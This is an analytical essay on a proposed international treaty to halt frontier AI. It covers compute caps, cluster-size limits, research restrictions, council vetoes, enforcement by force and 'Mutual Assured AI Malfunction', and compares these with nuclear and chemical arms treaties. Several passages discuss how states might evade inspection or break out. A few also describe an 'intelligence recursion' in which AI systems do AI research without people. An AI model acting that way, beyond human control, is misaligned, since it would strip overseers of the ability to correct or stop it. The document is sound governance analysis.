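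| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 34 minutes | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3.4 minutes | 5.6 hours | 117 days |

Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and 2 years for the first two figures in the top row because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed. Under either assumption, the owner of the largest undeclared cluster could reach the monitoring threshold in a couple of weeks but would need years to reach the main cap. MIRI notes that a two-year training run would be longer than any before it and that someone might notice it.

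The limit on cluster size does much less to prevent people from improving old models than from training new ones. Sixteen H100s can reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about five months, or two and a half at 8-bit precision, so somebody with a legal, undeclared cluster and a downloaded model could break that limit within a year.

At the other end of the table, a training run on a declared cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the main cap in under six hours. An inspector who visited once a day could miss four forbidden runs between visits. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor the site continuously, recognise a forbidden run within an hour or two and be able to stop it themselves, because governments would be unlikely to agree on a response in the remaining time.

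Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would violate the agreement, but the model might not be dangerous. Breakout time, the period between a state's decision to cheat and its completion of the forbidden system, depends on how much compute that system needs. If it needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a government that expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s would need about four months to train it, long enough for other states to respond. The New Carlisle site, with 690,000 H100-equivalents, could do the same training in 17 days if all its chips ran as one cluster. Consolidation makes cheating easier to detect, but it also puts the hardware for a quick breakout in one place.

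States could get a much longer breakout time by destroying the chips and dismantling the industry that makes them, since a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose its existing AI services, and because they think strong verification, backed by a willingness to enforce the rules, would be enough. Their plan therefore relies on other governments to act within weeks or months of a breakout, which would be hard for an alliance of rivals.

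### Why the caps differ a thousandfold

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in the draft agreement and three other proposals: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah and others; *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre; and ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*. In the table below, the limits on cluster speed are converted into H100s at their 16-bit rating.

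| Proposal | Approval, monitoring or licence above | Training prohibited above | Cluster regulated above | Cluster prohibited above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | no figure |
| Al Ramiah and others | no figure | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 100 H100s | about 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 1,000 H100s | about 100,000 H100s |

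The MIRI cap is low because MIRI wants a margin below existing models. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice the largest training runs of late 2025, would have let every developer at the time repeat its largest run if it could get a licence. A government could adopt that cap without making its leading companies use less compute per run than they already had. Whether the cap would be safe depends on how far above the 2025 frontier the danger begins, which nobody knows how to determine. Miotti's proposals range from 10²⁴ FLOP in his 2023 treaty to 10²⁷ in *A Narrow Path*.

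Some of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of rule. Under the two plans with the highest caps, regulators could refuse a licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, so a strict regulator could make the effective ceiling only ten times as high as MIRI's. Those plans also limit the size of clusters, which affects breakout time more than the cap does. If those limits apply to the chips' rated speed and clusters run at half that speed, the largest cluster allowed under *A Narrow Path* would need more than six years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and the largest under Aguirre's plan would need about 230 days. The MIRI draft would let the technical body slow chips down but doesn't specify by how much, and it allows declared clusters of any size. Although its cap is the strictest of the four, it therefore depends the most on inspectors reacting quickly.

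MIRI also allowed for better algorithms when choosing the cap. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and says more recent data suggest a faster decline. At the threefold rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of a thousand in a little over six years. MIRI set the cap low partly because it expected the agreement to be one or two years away.

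MIRI gave less weight to enforcement, although it noted that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips.

### Why the draft also restricts research

If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, then after five years a developer could match the capability of a 10²⁴ FLOP training run with 1/243 of the compute, about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The smaller run would fall below the monitoring threshold, and 16 H100s could complete it in six days. The coalition would have to keep lowering its limits and searching for smaller clusters, until it was trying to regulate home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

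Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size could undermine the agreement before anyone had time to amend it. An entirely different approach to AI might need little specialised hardware, in which case counting chips would achieve very little.

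Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research into better AI chips, new ways of manufacturing them, and methods for spreading training over many sites. The technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which states must monitor, and prohibited research, which they must prevent. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

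That line would be difficult to draw. A method for training a drug-discovery model on less data might work just as well for a general-purpose model, and the inventor might not know until someone tried it. The prohibition would also greatly affect ordinary academic life, because states would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited work. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the American law that makes some nuclear information secret even when a private citizen comes up with it. They acknowledge that the courts have never settled whether that law is constitutional.

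To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier work. Monitoring a few thousand people is feasible, but some 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of the field. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret programme, but acknowledge that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers might go undetected.

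The draft also assumes that AI systems cannot do much of this research themselves. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to make much progress toward superintelligence just by running. Models have improved considerably since. If a permitted model can discover better training methods, inspectors would have to check what it was working on, as well as whether the chips were training or running it. Scher and colleagues accept that controls on inference would be more invasive, which is one reason they want the halt early.

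### Is sixteen chips far too low?

Sixteen H100s would need about 2,000 years to repeat one of the largest training runs of late 2025, and none of the models from those runs caused a catastrophe. A critic could reasonably ask why such a small cluster needs inspection. The limit could be raised to about 64 H100s, and an undeclared cluster would still need about 50 years to train a frontier model, even if algorithms had become ten times as efficient.

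MIRI answers that its draft prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which 64 H100s would reach in about a year, or in six months at 8-bit precision. This is convincing only if the cap is right. Someone who thinks a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is harmless has no reason to worry about a cluster that needs a year to do 1/500 of that computation.

The critic's tenfold allowance for better algorithms is a stronger reason for caution, because it covers only about two years of progress at threefold a year. After seven years at that rate, 16 H100s could match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under a year, if a good enough model would fit in their memory. The case for so low a limit therefore depends on how well the research restrictions work. A limit of 16 is stricter than necessary for many years if they hold, but soon too high if they fail completely.

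Raising the limit to 64 chips would spare some university laboratories and small companies, but it would do little to make the limit easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably, and the same is likely true of 64. A limit that inspectors could enforce reliably might have to be closer to 10,000, but a cluster of that size would pass the draft's main training cap in 2.3 days. A coalition would therefore have to choose between a limit low enough to protect the cap and one it could enforce. MIRI chose the low limit, presumably because even an imperfectly enforced limit would deter people who don't want to risk prosecution.

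### Would it take a surveillance state?

The objection that such controls would require a police state came up again in 2026 over a different plan. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and recommends that course, which it calls Plan A. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that would give both countries time to become confident that their systems were safe. Unlike the MIRI draft, Plan A would let AI keep improving, under a gradually rising ceiling.

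Its rules on chips are much like Articles V to VII. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, all new and existing chips would go to secure data centres that both countries could audit. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by Scott Alexander, who writes that blog and co-wrote the AI Futures Project's previous scenario, adds that chip factories, their customers and the data centres would all register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their runs, and prove that they were running the code they claimed. Eventually, software in the chips would let either country halt them at any time.

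Critics called this an Orwellian dystopia and a global panopticon. Alexander replies that it resembles the way the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register, submit to inspections and secure their stock. Doctors and patients put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14, and most people never notice the system. AI chips come from fewer factories, owned by bigger companies, so he expects them to be easier to regulate. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. He also says that American rules of January 2026 already require chipmakers to check their customers' identity and security, and that hardly anyone complained.

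Alexander concedes some drawbacks. From 2030, companies could no longer publish the weights of newly trained models. Plan A would instead make them publish the research behind their models, so that others with enough compute could build something similar, but he worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without this requirement. Governments might also have to tax consumer electronics or require new designs for them, because enough phones and laptops working together could train a frontier model. Plan A estimates that this would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and laptops, too many for anyone to assemble in secret.

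That reassurance may not last, because Alexander allows for growth in the number of devices but not for better algorithms. If the compute needed to match today's frontier keeps falling threefold a year, less than half a per cent of today's devices would be enough after three years. Plan A could speed up that fall by making companies publish their methods, whereas the MIRI draft would try to stop anyone from developing better algorithms.

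Alexander's comparison works well for the hardware rules in Plan A and the MIRI draft, because they apply mainly to companies, which governments routinely inspect. It does not cover MIRI's research restrictions, under which officials would interview scientists and track their jobs, since the regulation of Xanax does not stop chemists from teaching. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, and suggest limiting them with narrow legal mandates, transparency and multilateral control. They also argue that having no agreement would be worse, because one to ten people might then control superintelligence. That argument will persuade only readers who think superintelligence is fairly likely to arrive soon and to obey someone.

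Their better argument is that algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed to reach a given capability. A home computer with a fifth of an H100's speed would need about 320 years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after a little more than five years the same computer could match the capability of that run with a single year's work, leaving memory aside. A government determined to prevent such runs would then have to watch everyone who owned a computer. Watching several thousand researchers is a serious intrusion, but if it stopped algorithmic progress, it would spare everybody else from surveillance. If it failed, the coalition would have to choose between much wider surveillance and giving up the cap.

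## The 2025 draft agreement: leading states, other signatories and states outside

The MIRI draft sets the same training caps for every state that signs it, but gives most of the power to apply or change those caps to an Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China. States that stay outside the agreement cannot normally buy AI chips from members, and if they try to build superintelligence, members may attack their data centres.

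### Three groups of states

The council sets policy and the budget, approves challenge inspections and appoints the head of the technical body. All members must agree to any "proactive" decision, and any member can veto the technical body's actions. Other states may join the council later. Scher and colleagues leave the choice of these states to negotiation, but want to keep the council small so that it can amend the agreement quickly.

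The draft gives some powers to the United States and China by name, regardless of who else joins the council. Every training run between the monitoring threshold and the main cap, in any member state, needs their inspectors' approval. They may interview another country's researchers, and the technical body must pass them everything it learns, unfiltered. A French laboratory would therefore have to show its code to American and Chinese officials before a medium-sized training run, but French officials would have no say over an American laboratory's run.

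| | United States and China | Other signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training caps | must obey | must obey | have not agreed to them, but may face sanctions or force for exceeding them |
| AI chips | may own and buy, under monitoring | may own and buy, under monitoring | members normally refuse to sell |
| Chipmaking equipment | transfers need council consensus | transfers need council consensus | members normally refuse to sell |
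| Challenge inspections | may request or block | may request, but not block | have no duty to admit inspectors |
| Amendments | decide by consensus | may recommend | no role |

Besides restricting sales of AI chips to outsiders, members would need the technical body's permission to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member states over the internet, under monitoring.

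Taiwan, the main producer of advanced AI chips, does not fit easily into any of these groups, because China claims it as its own territory and would be unlikely to accept it as a separate signatory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Without a similar arrangement, the ban on supplying outsiders would cut off equipment to the factories that members depend on for chips.

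### Can an accused state block an inspection?

Any signatory may ask for a challenge inspection, but Article X requires the council to approve it by consensus. No clause requires an accused council member to recuse itself. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory by withholding consent.

Either could probably also block a finding that a state has violated the agreement. Article XI leaves that finding to the council, along with the choice of penalty, such as giving up hardware. The draft doesn't define a "proactive" decision, so a lawyer might argue that the term excludes findings of fact, but it surely covers a decision to impose a penalty.

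China could stop the council from sending inspectors if Japan suspected it of hiding a cluster. If China suspected a secret cluster in Japan, Japan would have no vote and would escape inspection only if the United States objected. Japan would have to open the site within 24 hours after the council approved the visit. It could reject individual inspectors, but the technical body would keep lists of acceptable ones to prevent a long dispute.

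After a veto, monitoring at declared clusters would continue, and both powers would go on spying on each other. The refusal would itself look suspicious, and each power could still act under Article XII without the council's permission. But challenge inspections are meant to settle doubts before governments resort to threats, and the veto makes them least dependable between the two states most able to cheat.

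A different version of the treaty avoids this problem. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of its wording with the MIRI draft but has a council of fifteen. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold seats, and the other signatories would elect members to fill the other ten. A majority could approve an inspection, so the United States, if accused, would have only one of the fifteen votes. Each signatory would also have a vote at an annual conference that sets overall policy. The international agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation.

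That version is much more equal, but it would let other countries vote to send inspectors into American and Chinese military sites. Scher and colleagues say that decision-making power in their draft reflects "underlying geopolitical realities", and they expect both countries to insist on doing their own verification. They are probably right that the two would find a small council easier to accept, but under that arrangement each could block inspections of itself.

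Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the training caps, but it also makes the caps hard to tighten. The head of the technical body could lower a cap in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. If algorithms kept improving despite the research restrictions, the coalition would need to lower the caps, and either power could veto that.

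Together, the United States and China could also amend the agreement without anyone else's consent. Amendments take effect once the council agrees, and the council can ignore other signatories' recommendations. The two states could, for example, raise the cap or create an exempt laboratory for themselves.

### The same cap, different losses

Even if the caps applied to every country in the same way, some countries would lose more than others. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI, which a country with no frontier developers doesn't have. The draft also restricts research into better chips and algorithms, which would make it harder for the United States to regain an advantage later. In late 2025, however, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, so the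 lead was not very long.

The exemption for existing models, by contrast, favors companies that have already trained large ones. A company that had trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could go on selling access to it, while a newcomer could use at most 1/500 as much compute to train a competitor. At the old rate of algorithmic progress, the newcomer would need almost six years to make up that difference. The research restrictions are meant to stop that progress, so the better they work, the longer the newcomer would stay behind. Anyone could run the many models whose weights are already public, but countries without a leading developer would have to rely on foreign companies for access to other models.

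Under the exemption, a model trained before the agreement takes effect remains legal, whatever its size, and the draft sets no limit on training between signature and that date. A government that expected a long freeze would therefore have good reason to encourage its companies to finish their largest runs first. The United States could do this most easily, because its companies have the most chips. Negotiators could remove the incentive by choosing an earlier cut-off date, but they would then need a way to establish when each model was trained.

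The technical body could also authorise special training runs above the cap, but either of the council's two members could veto them. The draft does not require the council to treat applications equally, so the two members could approve each other's projects and refuse everyone else's. Under the fifteen-member version, such an exemption would need a two-thirds vote, which would make that bargain harder.

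The exemption for research on narrow applications treats states most equally, because it requires no special treatment from the council and a state without a frontier laboratory could use it as freely as the United States could. But if the research needed a training run above the monitoring threshold, American and Chinese inspectors would still have to approve it.

### Why states might join, and how they could leave

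The United States and China would need other states to join the agreement, or at least to comply with it. Scher and colleagues think that without worldwide enforcement it would fail once the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. They expect nearly all countries to follow if those two lead.

Members could keep and buy AI chips, run existing models and perhaps receive promises of security. They would avoid sanctions, and the council's members would pay for the technical body. These benefits would matter most to a country that wanted its own data centres. A country without such plans could stay outside and rent the chips and AI services it needed. Scher and colleagues mention cutting off this access as a possible further step, but that would also punish people in countries with no realistic prospect of building a dangerous system.

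A middle-sized power would have serious reasons to refuse to join. It would have to show its developers' code to officials from two stronger countries and restrict its own scientists, under rules that those countries could change without asking it. Scher and colleagues accept that other states with large economies or armed forces will join only if it serves their interests. A seat on the council would be an obvious incentive, but every new seat would add another veto over inspections and penalties.

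Scher and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that neither of the two leading powers was worried enough to sign. MIRI suggests in its summary that a crisis or near miss might change this. It proposes that the two powers start with joint commitments and limited exchanges of information, then negotiate verified limits, and bring in other countries later.

Leaving the agreement would be harder than joining it. Under Article XV, a state could withdraw on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During that year it would have to destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or send them to places abroad that the council approved. It would then be a non-signatory, unable to buy replacements and still subject to Article XII.

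These terms would stop a state from joining to build up hardware and then leaving to use it, but only if it obeyed them while withdrawing, which a government determined to leave might not do. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months, well within the notice period. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from continuing its weapons programme after it left the nuclear treaty. They mention stronger safeguards that their draft leaves out, such as installing switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, or keeping important hardware in third countries.

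The draft also does not settle how a leading state would leave. If the United States gave notice, it would have to send its chips to places approved by a council whose only other member might be China. The draft does not specify whether a departing member would keep its veto during the year after it gave notice.

### From sanctions to force

Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against anyone trying to build superintelligence, whether or not their country has signed. Members would have to assist reasonable measures by others, or at least not obstruct them, but would not themselves have to enforce the ban against outsiders.

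A member with credible evidence would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed or there was no time for them, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for overthrowing a government. The council would review the action, but the member would not need permission beforehand.

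Members would also promise not to retaliate against one another for measured actions of this kind. Taken literally, this would require the United States to accept a proportionate Chinese strike on an American data centre, which an American president would be very unlikely to do. The council would also struggle to decide whether the strike was proportionate, because China could block a finding against itself. The promise would not bind non-signatories.

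The draft treats any unauthorised training run above its caps as an attempt at superintelligence, so an outsider could fall under Article XII by training a model for around a million dollars. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate should rule out bombing a university over such a run, but the attacking state would be the first to judge whether an attack met that requirement.

Yudkowsky accepted greater dangers in his 2023 article. He wanted governments to fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war, and wanted nuclear-armed allies to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Scher and colleagues would use airstrikes only as a last resort. They mention force openly because they think deterrence works better when a government knows what to expect.

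How much risk a strike could justify depends on the cluster. Let *q* be the probability that the cluster would cause human extinction, *s* the share of that risk that a strike would remove, and *w* the probability that the strike would start a nuclear war. If extinction is *E* times as bad as nuclear war, the strike reduces the expected harm only if

*q* × *s* × *E* > *w*

Suppose extinction is ten times as bad as nuclear war and a strike would remove half the risk. If *q* is 10 per cent, the strike passes this test only if the chance of nuclear war is below 50 per cent. If *q* is one in 10,000, that chance must be below 0.05 per cent. Yudkowsky's *q* for superhuman AI is high, so even very dangerous strikes look worthwhile. But MIRI deliberately set its cap low for safety, so a run slightly above it would probably have a very low *q*, which weakens the case for using force. A supporter of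 the draft could answer that ignoring small violations would encourage larger ones, which is a good reason for sanctions but a weaker one for an airstrike.

### Sabotage without a treaty

States might threaten one another's AI projects even without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state appeared to be pursuing superintelligence, its rivals would disrupt the project, preferably by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by striking the data centres. States that expected this would have little to gain from trying.

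Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea against its critics. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and that no major power would wait to see whether it did. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research and development without people. They think current projects are easy to disrupt because data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, laboratories have poor security and supply chains are fragile.

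MAIM has no exempt laboratory and no council with a veto. The United States and China would be restrained by their ability to sabotage each other's projects. A country with weak intelligence services and armed forces would have little influence over either. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect that a state with a weak domestic AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

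Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to an agreement, because wary rivals will not accept a halt unless they can detect violations and stop them. The MIRI draft depends on the same threat. Scher and colleagues want chips in a few known places partly because they would be easier to disable there. The two proposals differ mainly in what would trigger a response. The draft sets numerical caps, while Hendrycks and Khoja think states can leave the line somewhat ambiguous and clarify it through talks. They point out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks without specifying how destructive.

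David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, objects that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals had time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that by most projections it would take months or years, and that states could choose an earlier line if those projections were wrong. An earlier line would probably have to depend on something outsiders could measure, such as compute, which would bring MAIM closer to the draft.

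### Escalation, law and mistaken evidence

A government that received an ultimatum about its data centres might refuse to comply because it suspected a bluff or feared that one concession would invite further demands. It might speed up its programme, hide its clusters or prepare to strike back. The danger is greatest with nuclear-armed states, which are also among those best able to build advanced AI.

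Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that states would consider sabotage even if no one had proposed MAIM. They want governments to respond in small, understood steps so that a rival can back down early. Their argument is a fair reply to anyone who compares MAIM with a world free of such threats, but it is less convincing when the alternative is a treaty with inspections, which could remove some of the suspicions that lead to sabotage.

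The small steps may also stop working. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow development on both sides, but warns that better surveillance and security could make projects very hard to sabotage, which would leave missile strikes as the only remaining threat and make the standoff dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja say that protecting a project so thoroughly would be slow and expensive, and would reveal hostile intentions. This would give a rival useful warning, but the rival would already have lost its milder options.

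A state might also decide that it had nothing to lose by continuing. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation argue, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, that a state that stops voluntarily loses its programme, which is about what it would lose in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of attack would still push a determined state towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on defence. The objection is strong if sabotage is the only penalty. Under the MIRI draft, stopping would be clearly better than being caught, because a member that stopped would keep its chips and existing models, while one that cheated could lose both and face sanctions.

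The legal case for force is weak. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but Article 51 preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The signatories also cannot waive a non-signatory's protection under the Charter. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, reportedly carried out by the United States and Israel. They also cite the two countries' airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These cases show that states carry out such attacks, but not that the attacks are lawful. A Security Council resolution would give firmer authority, but a permanent member could veto it to protect itself or an ally.

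Rehman and colleagues also call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the coercive act, and that norms will change as governments understand the danger. They note that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but until they do, a state that attacked a foreign data centre would have to persuade others that the owner had been seeking dominance, even though the owner might only have wanted a better medical model.

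A state could attack a data centre on faulty evidence, much as the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons stockpiles that did not exist. A data centre is easier to find than a hidden weapon, but its purpose is much harder to determine from outside, and a third party that wanted a war could forge evidence about it. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence could cause premature attacks, and see this as a reason for states to open their projects to one another.

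Under the MIRI draft, a member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council orders an inspection, the member must open the suspected site within 24 hours. States outside the agreement have no such duties, so the coalition would know less about them than about its members, even though it would be more likely to use force against them. Article XII does not require the coalition to offer outsiders the same procedure before an attack, but it could do so. The procedure would take about a week plus the council's deliberations, and if the suspected cluster had 100,000 H100s, the coalition would probably still have months to act.

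## Equal and unequal rules in nuclear, chemical and naval treaties

Some arms treaties bind every member alike, while others set different rules for different members, as the MIRI draft does with its three tiers. These treaties are the best available evidence on whether an AI agreement could last if it privileged some members or exempted some activities. But there are only a few of them, and they cover weapons that governments valued very differently.

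### Two classes of member

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five states keep nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must open its nuclear material to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The five do not have to accept inspections, though each has let the agency into some civilian plants.

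The cut-off date fell eighteen months before the treaty opened for signature, so no government could rush to test a bomb and join as a sixth nuclear power. The MIRI draft's exemption for existing models lacks this protection.

In return, Article IV of the treaty recognises the other members' right to civilian nuclear technology and promises them help in getting it, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The help with technology arrives sooner, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs. A member can therefore legally build much of what it needs for a weapon and then leave on three months' notice. An AI agreement that rewarded its members with chips would have the same problem.

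The NPT is usually counted as having 191 parties, including North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The treaty is not the only reason the number stayed low, since many of its members rely on American protection and many others never wanted a bomb. Still, nearly every state joined despite the treaty's unequal rules.

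Members complain that the five have not kept their side of the bargain. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) cites an estimate of 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian. That is far below the peak of around 70,000 in the 1980s, but New START, the last treaty limiting those two arsenals, expired in February 2026. In May the NPT's members failed, for the third time in a row, to agree on a final document at their periodic review. Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) mentions differing views on disarmament, while Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran. If Goodman is right, inequality was not the immediate cause, though it probably did not help.

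An exemption for India, which has not signed the treaty, also weakened the bargain. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has a rule against supplying countries that keep some of their nuclear plants closed to inspectors, but it waived that rule for India in 2008. India got much of what Article IV offers without giving up its bombs. A large country that refused to sign an AI agreement might expect a similar waiver of the ban on chip sales, especially if it was a major buyer.

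### The submarine exemption

The NPT forbids its non-nuclear members to make nuclear explosives, but does not forbid them to use nuclear energy for other military purposes, such as powering a submarine. Navies don't want foreign inspectors near their reactors, so paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard inspection agreement lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection while using it for such a purpose. The state must promise not to make weapons with the material, tell the agency its quantity and composition, and agree on when inspections will resume.

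No state had used this exemption when Australia announced in 2021, under the AUKUS pact with the United States and Britain, that it would acquire nuclear-powered submarines. American and British naval reactors run on weapons-grade uranium. Outside estimates are that one submarine carries hundreds of kilograms of it, and the IAEA assumes that about 25 kilograms could make a bomb. China objects that two nuclear powers would be handing bomb material to a non-nuclear state. The three governments answer that Australia will receive the fuel in sealed, welded reactors and will have no plant for turning it into weapons material.

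Even people who trust Australia may worry about which countries will use the exemption next. Brazil is developing a nuclear submarine, and Iranian officials have talked of building one. A government with worse intentions could use the exemption to withdraw uranium for a submarine and then delay finishing it.

The AI equivalent of the submarine exemption would be a rule that let armed forces declare a cluster for weather forecasting or battle simulations and then keep inspectors out. That rule would be harder to justify, because a navy would need months to cut the fuel out of a hull and process it, but an operator could switch a cluster from simulations to training in minutes.

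### One rule for everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same rules to all 193 parties, which must give up chemical weapons and destroy any they have. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017 and the United States in 2023, each several years after the deadline.

The convention does exempt some laboratories, but on equal terms. Each state may make up to a tonne a year of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medicine or protection against attack, mostly at one small facility that it declares to inspectors. A similar exemption for AI would give every state its own laboratory and so avoid the dispute over who would control MAGIC. But it would suit AI poorly, because a tonne of nerve agent is too little to fight a war with, whereas a single training run might be what the agreement was meant to prevent.

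Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. According to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, the Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, which is 31 of its 41 members. The council has twelve hours to decide, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Under the MIRI draft, an inspection would go ahead only if the United States and China both agreed.

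Yet no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 24 years, and none is known to have done so since. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years without requesting one. No party requested one after the 2018 chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma either, which killed about 43 people according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020). A government that makes a request may have to reveal its intelligence sources, will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and may face a request in return. The threat of an inspection may also have deterred some cheating, but the lack of requests doesn't show whether it did.

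The convention's rules are also less equal in practice than on paper. The American law that implements the convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the treaty does not allow.

The body that runs the convention eventually acted against Syria by another route. In 2020 a special team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes this as the first time the organisation's secretariat had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, four years after the attacks, which would be too slow for an AI agreement.

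The convention is still the best example of a strict, equal ban that nearly every state has joined. But the great powers gave up little by accepting it, because by the 1990s they had nuclear weapons and accurate bombs, and little military use for gas. Governments expect advanced AI to be much more useful to them than gas was.

### Two equals with missiles

A closer precedent for the United States and China is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, because it covered weapons that both parties valued. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Although the rule was the same for both, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the United States. Each country inspected the other's bases and kept a permanent team outside one of the other's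 missile factories. If one side obstructed inspectors, the other could do the same, which gave both a reason to cooperate.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the inspection systems of this treaty and its successors for long-range missiles. These systems faced at most a few serious attempts at cheating, such as the development of a banned missile, and detected all of them. This record is encouraging, but it would not include violations that nobody detected.

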